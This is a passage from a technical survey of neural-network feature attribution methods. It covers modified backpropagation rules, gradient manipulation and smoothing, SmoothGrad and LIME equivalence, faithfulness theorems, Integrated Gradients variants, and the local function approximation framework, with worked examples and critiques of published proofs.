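|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule (Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop) | yes | rank-1 theorem |
| αβ rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | yes | measured, no proof |
| PatternNet | yes | each layer's patterns lean towards the main direction of the data |
| PatternAttribution | yes | mostly measured |
| Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, RectGrad | yes | they cut out part of the backward signal, mainly negative values |
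| LRP-ε on ReLU networks | no | equals gradient × input |
| DeepLIFT | no | positive and negative relevance mix |

DeepLIFT gives the clearest evidence for this explanation. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights turn one into the other at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ far enough also prevents convergence, but the maps become noisy.

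Practitioners often use LRP-ε for the last layers and the αβ rule for the rest. With this combination on the VGG-16 image classifier, the last layers could change how strongly each region showed up, but not the details within a region.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and methods that treat the model as a black box all avoid this failure, but that doesn't guarantee they pass every randomisation test. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did poorly in the test by Lin and colleagues, perhaps because both multiply by the input.

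In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different explanation. They group Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, the $z^+$ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition as "negative filtering rules", which bring the result of the backward pass closer to the units' activations by deleting terms. They prove that such a rule approximately reproduces the input image in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction. A second theorem, for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, explains why the resemblance builds up over several layers.

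This covers Guided Backpropagation, which the rank-1 theorem doesn't, and it makes a different prediction. On the rank-1 account, the map keeps its direction regardless of the top layers, so deleting most of their weights should affect it as little as randomising them. Zheng and colleagues found that deletion damaged the maps much more. That counts against the simplest version of the account, but Sixt and colleagues had already noted that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, which leaves the top layers some influence over each region.

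Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps should not be read as scores but do display information the model uses. Their theorem makes the second claim doubtful, because a rule that reproduces the input for a random network cannot by itself show what a trained network relies on.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) brings gradients and the αβ rule back into one family. It describes the backward pass as a game where two players move from the output towards the input and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. On ReLU networks, the gradient is the difference between the players' weighted visits to each input. A second version of the game gives the whole αβ family. The distribution over routes differs between trained and randomised networks even when the maps look alike. The backward calculation therefore retains information about the later layers, but a user can't recover it from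 the map alone, because the map adds the routes up into one score per pixel.

### Scores move with the curvature of the model

Gradient scores can change completely while the prediction stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, yet the new explanation looked like one for a cat. They repeated this with 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, and the predicted class never changed.

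Their explanation is curvature. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For the gradient scaled to length 1, written $n(x)$, they prove

$$\|n(x)-n(\tilde x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,D(x,\tilde x) \le \beta\, C\, D(x,\tilde x)$$

where $D$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem assumes softplus units, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, which approach ReLUs as $\beta$ grows. It also requires that the gradient not get too close to zero.

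A similar bound holds for the unscaled gradient, with curvature measured by the matrix of second derivatives. In the model $3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ with $x_2 = 1$, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 changes the gradient from $(11, 8)$ to $(11.4, 8.82)$, or 9.1 times the change in the input. The second derivatives limit this ratio to 10.6. Gradient scores need a bound on how fast the gradient changes, which ReLU networks lack because their gradient jumps at every kink. ReLU networks do have a bound on how fast the output changes, which is all that removal-based methods need.

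Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy is to explain a smoother copy of the network, which keeps the trained weights but replaces the ReLUs with softplus units, with $\beta$ around 1. This restored the original maps of manipulated images for all six methods, although the theorem covers only the gradient. The maps remained much harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. For a network with a single unit, the technique is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. It takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

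Smoothing does not protect gradient scores from someone who can change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a model's values on realistic inputs do not determine its slope in directions that lead away from those inputs. Suppose every row of the data satisfies $x_1 = 2x_2$. Adding $4(x_1 - 2x_2)$ to the small model then changes no prediction on the data, but the gradient at $(2,1)$ goes from $(11, 8)$ to $(15, 0)$, so the score of $x_2$ drops to zero. Gradient scores therefore lack the strong implementation invariance of conditional removal.

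### SmoothGrad and a version of LIME agree

LIME runs the model on altered inputs and SmoothGrad averages derivatives, yet one version of LIME has the same expected scores as SmoothGrad. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define C-LIME for continuous features. It draws altered inputs $A$ from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs, without distance weights or a penalty. They prove that both methods have the expected scores

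$$\phi = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(A, f(A))$$

C-LIME fits a least-squares regression. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the standard solution, $\Sigma\phi = \mathrm{cov}(A, f(A))$.

For SmoothGrad, let $p$ be the normal density. Its gradient is $\nabla p(a) = -\Sigma^{-1}(a-x)\,p(a)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(A)] = -\int f(a)\,\nabla p(a)\,da = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[(A-x)f(A)]$$

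and the last average is the covariance. Statisticians know this identity as Stein's lemma.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give $(11,\ 8+2\sigma^2)$ on the small model at $(2,1)$ when $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. Ordinary LIME, which switches features off, gave $(12, 6)$ with the weights used earlier, so the theorem doesn't extend to it. Integration by parts also requires a model without jumps. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME still detects a nearby step.

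A robustness bound for one method now covers the other. Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient's length never exceeds $M$, the expected scores have Lipschitz constant $M/(2\sigma)$. That constant is too small, because for $f(x) = M|x|$, SmoothGrad's score at zero changes at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M/\sigma \approx 0.8M/\sigma$. The proof seems to have lost a factor of 2 when converting a distance between two normal distributions into a difference between averages. The theorem holds with the constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M/\sigma$, and the example shows that no smaller constant works for every model. Unlike the bounds for removal, this constant doesn't grow with the number of features.

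These results concern averages over infinitely many samples. To get within $\epsilon$ of the average with probability $1-\delta$, SmoothGrad needs on the order of

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

samples, for some constant $C$ that the theorem leaves unspecified. The bound for C-LIME grows with $d\ln(d/\delta)$ and rises steeply as $\sigma$ shrinks. Going from 10 features to 1,000 with $\delta = 0.05$ multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by about 1.9 and C-LIME's by about 190. In their 2021 experiments both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

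Smoothing changes the function that the scores describe. SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of the model's average over the noise, which only approximates the gradient of the model itself. In the small model with $\sigma = 2$, the score of $x_2$ is 16, twice the true slope. For $M|x|$ at a distance of $\sigma/2$ from the kink, the true slope is $M$, but SmoothGrad gives $0.38M$. Increasing $\sigma$ improves the robustness bound but widens the region where these errors occur.

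Smoothing also doesn't make a gradient measure a feature's contribution instead of a slope. In a simulated regression in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the gradient and SmoothGrad both gave each feature with a linear effect a score of about 1, whatever its value, though SmoothGrad's scores varied less.

### When the gradient is the only faithful score

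Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue that the plain gradient is the right score for smooth models with continuous inputs. Under one of their two definitions of faithfulness, a method is locally qualitatively faithful if a positive score guarantees that slightly raising the feature raises the output and slightly lowering it lowers the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient satisfies this definition. They also prove that if any faithful method gives a positive score, the gradient is at least zero, and if it gives a negative score, the gradient is at most zero. They conclude that every qualitatively faithful method is "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient.

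This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The definition places no condition on a score of zero, so a method that gives every feature zero on every input is qualitatively faithful. A positive score is also compatible with a gradient of zero, as for $x^3$ at $x = 0$. The theorem establishes only that a faithful method's scores never have the opposite sign to the gradient. In the small model at $(2,1)$, every method in the opening comparison gives both features positive scores, so the condition cannot distinguish the methods there.

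Their quantitative definition is much stricter. For a small change $h$ in the input, it requires

$$f(x+h) = f(x) + \sum_i h_i\phi_i + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|}\to 0$$

Only the gradient satisfies this condition, which is also the textbook definition of the gradient. The disagreement is therefore about whether faithfulness should mean predicting the effect of small changes. In the small model, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 1.12. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.1, and the Shapley value, read as a slope, predicts 1.0. But lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 14, while the gradient predicts a fall of 22.

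Ancona and colleagues give an example in which the gradient and gradient × input are each useful for a different question. An investor's capital in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the second investment is the better place for another dollar. Gradient × input is \$105,000 for the first and \$10,000 for the second, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

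The same issue affects the experiments of Potyka and colleagues, who ranked features by the weights of a logistic regression and correlated this ranking with each method's scores on three datasets. The correlation was 1.000 for the gradient, at least 0.976 for LIME, and between $-0.07$ and 0.27 for SHAP. But SHAP measures a contribution relative to average data, so a feature with a large weight should score near zero when its value is close to average. The low correlations show that SHAP doesn't measure slopes, which it isn't designed to do.

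Potyka and colleagues also question whether explanations should be robust. They argue that if a model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation should too. By their definition, smoothing removes accurate information whenever the fluctuations come from the model itself.

### Two recent generalisations of Integrated Gradients

Path methods are another way to control noisy gradients, since users can adjust both the path and how it distributes credit. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the path, with a software framework that combines 17 attribution methods and lets users supply their own rule for updating the input at each step. Some of these rules come from adversarial attacks, which look for a small change that flips the prediction. An adversarial example can then serve as the reference input, so users don't have to choose an arbitrary baseline such as a black image.

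Zhu and colleagues design the framework to preserve completeness and sensitivity. Completeness holds for any smooth path, by the earlier argument for path methods. Under their formula for sensitivity, however, every feature that differs from the baseline must receive a nonzero score whenever the prediction changes. For $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, $x_2$ would need a nonzero score even though $f$ does not use it. Their verbal definition avoids this problem because it considers only differences that affect the output.

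Their definition of robustness covers the model's prediction, not the scores. Dombrowski and colleagues used images to show that a prediction can stay the same while the scores change completely. The framework can select explanations automatically using insertion and deletion tests, but the selection then depends on how those tests hide features.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path and change how each step's credit is divided. If the output changes by $df$ at some point on the path, feature $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of it:

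$$\phi_i = \int w_i\,df, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the partial derivative at that point. Among all weights that put enough emphasis on features with large squared gradients, these have maximum entropy, meaning they are the most evenly spread. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread. Because the weights sum to 1, the scores are complete for any $\tau$. An earlier method, IDGI, uses weights proportional to $g_i^2$. Integrated Gradients fits the formula only approximately because its weights can be negative.

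The stability theorem assumes that the model has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and its gradient has Lipschitz constant $L_g$. Write $\ell$ for the length of the path. If the input changes by a small vector $\eta$, the scores change by at most

$$\left(L_f+\tfrac12L_g\ell\right)\|\eta\|\left(1+R(\tau)\right), \qquad R(\tau)\approx\frac{L_f^2L_g\ell}{2\tau\left(L_f+\frac12L_g\ell\right)}$$

The first factor limits the effect of output changes along the path. $R(\tau)$ accounts for changes in the weights and shrinks as $\tau$ grows. The bound again depends on curvature, through $L_g$, so exact ReLU networks don't meet its assumptions. Since nobody can compute $L_f$ and $L_g$ exactly for most deep networks, Myana and colleagues chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment.

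A high temperature makes the scores more stable by making them depend less on the model. On the small model with a zero baseline, the scores are about $(13.9, 0.1)$ at $\tau = 3$ and $(8.1, 5.9)$ at $\tau = 100$, and they approach $(7, 7)$ as $\tau$ rises further. For the model $7x_1$, the unused $x_2$ gets 5.3 of the 14 units of credit at $\tau = 100$. The weights are also never negative at any temperature, so a feature that lowers the output can get a positive score. For $x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(2, -1)$, but the entropy-regularised method gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. It therefore fails even the weak sign condition of Potyka and colleagues.

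Across 11 image classifiers, Myana and colleagues report that their method's scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, and about 24% better at locating the object. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, the method led by only 0.44%, effectively a tie. These tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they don't measure whether the scores have moved closer together, which may explain some of the gain in stability. SmoothGrad scored lowest of the six methods on both tests that add pixels, for every classifier in the main comparison. The comparison didn't include the plain gradient, so it is unclear how much of SmoothGrad's poor performance comes from smoothing.

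## Methods as local approximations of the model

SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected scores because both describe how the model behaves at randomly shifted copies of the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to eight methods, four based on gradients and four on altered inputs. It treats all eight as fitting a simple model to the complicated one near the input. The methods disagree because they use different neighbourhoods or measure the error of the fit differently.

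### One fitting problem with two settings

Take a model $f$, an input $x$ and a class $\mathcal G$ of simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. Draw random noise $\xi$ from a distribution $\mathcal Z$ and combine it with $x$, by adding or multiplying, to get an altered input $x_\xi$. Local function approximation then chooses

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\left[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\right]$$

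where the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$. The weights of $g^*$ are the scores.

Han and colleagues also require $f$ and $g$ to accept the same inputs and the loss to be valid. A loss is valid if its average is zero exactly when $f(x_\xi) = g(x_\xi)$ for all noise that can occur.

| Method | Altered input | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x+\xi$ | normal, variance $\sigma^2$ | squared error |
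| SmoothGrad | $x+\xi$ | normal, variance $\sigma^2$ | gradient matching |
| Gradient | $x+\xi$ | normal, $\sigma\to0$ | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x$ | uniform from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | $\xi x$ | uniform from $a$ to 1, $a\to1$ | gradient matching |
| LIME | $x\odot\xi$ | masks, exponential kernel | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x\odot\xi$ | masks, Shapley kernel | squared error |
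| Occlusion | $x\odot\xi$ | masks with a single one | squared error |

The symbol $\odot$ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication, so multiplying by a mask sets some features to zero. The last five methods all use a baseline of zero.

Gradient matching compares slopes instead of outputs:

$$\ell = \left\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(\xi)\right\|^2$$

With additive noise, the slope of $f$ is $\nabla f(x+\xi)$, and a linear $g(\xi) = w^\top\xi$ has slope $w$ everywhere. The fit therefore minimises $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x+\xi)-w\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

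$$w = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\xi)\right]$$

which is SmoothGrad. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, this average becomes the plain gradient.

With multiplicative noise, the chain rule adds a factor of $x_i$ to the derivative with respect to the $i$-th multiplier. The same calculation then gives

$$w_i = x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

which is Integrated Gradients. If the multipliers stay close to 1, the average becomes gradient × input.

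Han and colleagues leave unclear whether this derivation uses one random multiplier or one per feature. They multiply the whole input by one random number in the main text but use a vector of $d$ numbers in the appendix. With one number, there is only one derivative to match, which fixes only the sum of the scores. That sum is 14 for the small model $3x_1+2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$. If each feature has its own independent multiplier, the altered inputs fill the whole box between zero and $x$, and the scores are $(10, 2.67)$. The scores match those of Integrated Gradients, $(11.33, 2.67)$, only if all the multipliers take the same random value and the loss still compares the derivative for each multiplier separately.

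The mask-based methods are already regressions. Drawing masks in proportion to LIME's weights gives the same fit, on average, as drawing them uniformly and weighting the errors. But the linear models in the table have no intercept, which changes LIME's scores. In the earlier example, where each missing feature divides a mask's weight by three, removing the intercept changes the scores from $(12, 6)$ to $(9.43, 3.43)$. KernelSHAP's two constraints must also be imposed exactly, because infinite weights cannot be sampling probabilities.

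Occlusion fits the table least well. A mask with a single 1 keeps one feature and removes the rest, so fitting $g$ to $f$ on these masks would give $(6, 0)$. To get Occlusion's $(14, 8)$, the proof fits $g$ to the drop $f(x) - f(x\odot(1-\xi))$ instead of to $f$.

### Which methods recover a linear model

If the model $f$ is linear, a linear approximation can match it exactly. Han and colleagues therefore propose model recovery as a guide for choosing a method. It requires that whenever $f$ belongs to the class $\mathcal G$, the fit returns $f$ for some noise distribution of the method's type.

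For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, where the output is 8, the three additive-noise methods (C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient) return the weights $(3, 2)$. The other five return the weights times the input, $(6, 2)$, because their losses evaluate $g$ at the noise $\xi$ instead of at the altered input $x\odot\xi$. These losses compare $f(x\odot\xi) = 6\xi_1+2\xi_2$ with $g(\xi)$, and the two match when $g$ has the weights $(6,2)$.

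Han and colleagues fix the problem by replacing $g(\xi)$ with $g(x_\xi)$. Integrated Gradients then becomes the average gradient along the line, without multiplication by the input, and gradient × input becomes the gradient.

For a linear $g$ without a penalty, the repair only divides each score by the feature's value. On the small model, it changes the Integrated Gradients scores from $(11.33, 2.67)$ to $(5.67, 2.67)$, which no longer sum to the output. If a feature's value is zero, multiplying it has no effect, so the repaired loss doesn't determine that feature's weight. Anyone who knows a nonzero $x$ can convert one version into the other. Model recovery thus favours slopes over contributions, but it doesn't show that contributions are unfaithful, since the scores $(6,2)$ predict exactly how removing either feature would change the linear model's output.

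Completeness and model recovery generally conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers any method that is complete, gives unused features zero, and scores a weighted sum of models by the weighted sum of their scores. A linear model is a sum of one-feature terms $w_jx_j$, plus a constant if it has an intercept. In each term, the other features get zero, so completeness gives feature $j$ the whole change from the baseline, $w_j(x_j-b_j)$. Feature $j$ keeps this score when the terms are added, but model recovery requires the score to be $w_j$. The two are equal only if $x_j-b_j=1$ or $w_j=0$.

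For a smooth model on inputs between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the distance between such scores and the gradient times $x-b$ by $\tfrac12 L_x d M$, where $L_x$ limits how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model and $M$ is the largest curvature. They conclude that all these methods behave like gradient × input, but this is justified only for models that are very nearly linear. For example, Lin and colleagues' theorem gives $L_x = 2\sqrt d$ for the Shapley value with baseline removal, so with 100 features the bound is $1000M$.

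The repair isn't enough for every class of models. If $f$ and $g$ are both sums of sine functions, $\sum_i\sin(w_ix_i)$, and $w_ix_i$ is a multiple of $\pi$ for every feature, then every mask gives an output of zero, and LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion have only zeros to fit. The problem extends beyond this example from Han and colleagues. At $x_i = 1$, the weights $\pi/6$ and $5\pi/6$ both give an output of one half, so masking, which either leaves $x_i$ at 1 or sets it to 0, can't distinguish them. Additive noise can, because it also evaluates the model between those two values.

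Han and colleagues recommend additive noise, or repaired multiplicative noise, for continuous data and masks for binary data. Even on binary data, masks recover a linear model only if every feature of the input equals 1. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1, 0)$, every mask leaves $x_2$ at 0, so masking can't recover its weight of 2.

For discrete data with more than two values, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing new ones. A designer chooses the class of simple models, the loss, the noise, and whether to add the noise or multiply by it. Their example is a sparse SmoothGrad, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero weight. For a linear $g$, this has a closed-form solution, although they state that it has none. The solution keeps each SmoothGrad score whose square exceeds $\lambda$ and sets the rest to zero. With $\lambda = 100$, the small model's scores of $(11,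 8.5)$ become $(11, 0)$.

### Do the methods meet the framework's conditions?

On continuous data, the five multiplicative-noise methods fail both conditions. $g$ takes multipliers or masks as inputs, while $f$ takes feature values. Han and colleagues write that fitting a model with binary inputs to one with continuous inputs, as LIME proposes, "is not true function approximation".

The losses aren't valid either. For $f = 3x_1+2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, the loss for Integrated Gradients is $\|(6,2)-w\|^2$. It is zero for $w = (6,2)$, although $g$ with those weights returns 14 at this input and $f$ returns 8. For the correct weights, $(3,2)$, the loss is 9. A valid loss would be zero for $(3,2)$ and positive for $(6,2)$.

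C-LIME has a smaller problem. In the same example, its loss is minimized at the right weights but never falls below $8^2 = 64$, because the appendix compares $f(x+\xi)$ with $g(\xi)$. Adding an intercept fixes this. SmoothGrad and the gradient satisfy the conditions up to a constant, because gradient matching is unaffected by any constant difference between $f$ and $g$.

Strictly speaking, the framework contains three of the eight methods on continuous data, and the other five only after the repair. A looser definition would include LIME without the repair. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) allows $g$ to work on different features from $f$, such as image segments where $f$ uses pixels. Its formula covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the gradient and two LIME variants. However, recovering $f$ no longer has a clear meaning, because $g$ and $f$ take different inputs.

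Han and colleagues exclude several popular methods for three reasons:

- Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad can produce scores that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. (Grad-CAM weights a network's final feature maps by their gradients to make a coarse heatmap.)
- DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack implementation invariance, which any function approximator must have.
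- Methods that report the absolute value of the gradient cannot recover negative weights.

The boundary is less sharp than the list suggests. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-ε equals gradient × input on ReLU networks, so on those networks it does match a row of the table. The framework's general results concern faithfulness, meaning a small error between $g$ and $f$ on a stated neighbourhood, and it has no theorem about robustness.

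### The no free lunch theorem

The main general result is that no explanation fits well everywhere. Write $\ell(f,g,z)$ for the loss at a single input $z$, and let

$$d(f,\mathcal G) = \min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{z}\ \ell(f,g,z)$$

be the worst error of the best simple model over all possible inputs. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation $g^*$ fits near $x$, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

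The proof takes the input $z_{\text{adv}}$ where $g^*$ has its largest loss and draws new inputs uniformly from the line segment between $x$ and $z_{\text{adv}}$. The segment includes $z_{\text{adv}}$, so the largest loss of $g^*$ on it is also its largest loss anywhere. This loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, because no simple model has a largest loss below that.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood after the explanation is fixed, and $z_{\text{adv}}$ may be far from $x$ or unlike any real data. The theorem also bounds only the largest loss. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ on inputs from 0 to 1, with the tangent at $x = 0.5$ as the explanation and squared error as the loss. The best straight line has a largest loss of $1/64 \approx 0.016$. The tangent's loss at $x = 1$ is 0.0625, as expected from the theorem, but its average loss between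 0.5 and 1 is only 0.0125.

The bound depends heavily on which inputs count as possible. If the inputs run from 0 to 2 instead, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ grows 16-fold to 0.25. When $f$ is close to some $g \in \mathcal G$ everywhere, the bound is close to zero, and when $f$ belongs to $\mathcal G$ the theorem is trivial. The theorem also doesn't compare methods. Even the best simple model has a loss of $d(f,\mathcal G)$ somewhere, so the theorem does not imply that another explanation would do better in the bad neighbourhood.

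Han and colleagues claim that the theorem holds for every instance of their framework. But the proof builds its neighbourhood with additive noise and evaluates $f$ and $g$ at the same input, so it doesn't apply directly to the five methods whose losses pass only the noise to $g$.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a related result about how far the data have to shift. Suppose that an explanation predicts outcomes with an average loss within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's overall, but at least $\delta$ higher than the true model's in some region. If a fraction $\lambda$ of new inputs comes from that region and the rest from the original data, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least $\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$.

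For example, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.05 once 30% of the inputs come from the bad region. Li describes the necessary shift as small, which is true only if the gap is small relative to $\delta$. Still, unlike the no free lunch theorem, the result concerns average loss and gives the size of the shift. Li's definition of faithfulness differs from agreement with $f$, however, because it compares predictions with real outcomes.

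### Experiments on life expectancy and credit data

In 2022, Han and colleagues tested their results on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records for predicting life expectancy from 20 features, such as a country's health spending. The second, HELOC, has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, for predicting from 24 features whether the applicant kept up with payments. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks on each dataset, and explained 100 randomly chosen test points per model.

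The first experiment compared standard software implementations of seven of the methods, all except C-LIME, with fits of the corresponding rows in the table. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. The methods also formed two clusters, one containing SmoothGrad and the gradient, and the other containing LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

A linear model would produce these clusters, and the networks may have been close to linear. On the WHO data, the networks' squared errors were only about 16 to 17% lower than linear regression's, and on HELOC their accuracy was 75%, compared with 74% for logistic regression. The clusters might well break up on a model with strong interaction effects. On the small model, for instance, Occlusion and the Shapley value differ by 4 points on each feature.

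The second experiment tested model recovery, using regressions for both $f$ and $g$. As the theory predicts, SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights times the input.

In the third experiment, the researchers altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed. If a method is good, its lowest-scoring features should barely affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the five multiplicative-noise methods did best. When they added normal noise, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. Altering the highest-scoring features instead gave consistent results.

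Which method scored best therefore depended on the test. Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of the no free lunch theorem, but the same reversal occurs for linear models, where the theorem is vacuous. For example, for $3x_1+2x_2$ at $(1,4)$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 8, so $x_2$ matters more. Adding equal amounts of noise to each input makes $x_1$ matter more, by 3 to 2. The contributions $(3,8)$ and the slopes $(3,2)$ are both exactly right, but the first test favors the contributions and the second favors the slopes.

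Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, generalise this point by writing the tests themselves as one formula. A test chooses which altered inputs to compare with $x$, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. One test that fits the formula is infidelity, proposed by Yeh and colleagues:

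$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - \left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. This is almost the same as local function approximation with squared error, so whoever picks the distribution of $I$ has also picked the best possible explanation. Infidelity also treats scores as slopes. At $(1,4)$, the scores $(3,2)$ have zero infidelity whatever the distribution, even if $I$ sets features to zero, while the contributions $(3,8)$ predict that removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 32 instead of 8.

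Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two common tests of feature subsets, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each reverse another's ranking. Sufficiency measures how little the output drops when only the chosen features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when they are removed. For the model $\max(x_1,x_2)+0.5x_3$ with every feature equal to 1, keeping only $x_1$ preserves more of the output than keeping only $x_3$, so sufficiency ranks $x_1$ higher. But removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output, because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, so comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ higher.

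They argue that the use of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. Their case study is the notice listing the principal reasons for a refusal, which US lenders must send when they refuse credit. They examine a bank's proposal to choose these reasons by Shapley values with baseline removal, and find that the rules on such notices support some of the proposal's choices but leave others open. The use of an explanation seems a better guide to choosing a test than model recovery, which favours slopes whatever the user wants to know.

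### Choosing the neighbourhood and the simple model

Han and colleagues let the user choose the size of the neighbourhood, and LIME illustrates how much this choice matters. LIME's altered images are the corners of a box between the image and the reference, so they all lie on one side of the input. Tan and colleagues found that the altered images were on average about 0.7 times the length of $x$ away from the original, as expected from dropping half of the features. They also found that two runs of LIME on the same image, with 16,384 samples each, could agree poorly on which segments were important.

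Tan and colleagues attribute this instability to LIME's weights. With 20 segments and a width of 0.25, their formula gives a mask that drops half of the segments a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost all samples therefore have negligible weight, and the penalty pushes the scores towards zero. However, this diagnosis depends on the formula, since the same mask has a weight of 0.25 in the version that Lin and colleagues found in LIME's popular software. To fix the instability, Tan and colleagues draw samples close to the input on all sides, which also removes the dependence on a reference.

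Even with better sampling, someone has to set LIME's width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slightly changing the width could change LIME's coefficients a lot on a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Since the true local importance is unknown, there is no obvious way to tell which width is right.

A more flexible $g$ can reduce the error at any given width. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace the linear model with a piecewise linear one and sample from a ball around the input. They compared their method, HF-LIME, with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same sampling but keeps a linear $g$. The root mean square errors below are for predicted probabilities on a dataset of wines:

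| Model explained | Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.652 | 0.303 | 0.245 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

At LIME's default width, LEMON already achieves most of the improvement for naive Bayes, so most of it comes from the sampling. The test inputs come from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which gives both methods an advantage over LIME. Averaged over all the comparisons, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

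HF-LIME fits better, but its scores are harder to interpret. It scores a feature by adding up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve it, including pieces that are inactive at the input. If $g$ contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-5)$, that piece's coefficient counts towards the score of $x_1$ even at $x_1 = 2$, where the piece is flat.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead make $g$ simpler. They code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$, allow at most $k$ nonzero weights, and require $g(x) = f(x)$. In one example, an applicant has a low debt ratio but a short credit history, and the model sets an interest rate of 8%. In the two-term explanation, the debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points and the credit history raises it by 11. Here $f$ and $g$ do have the same inputs, as Han and colleagues require.

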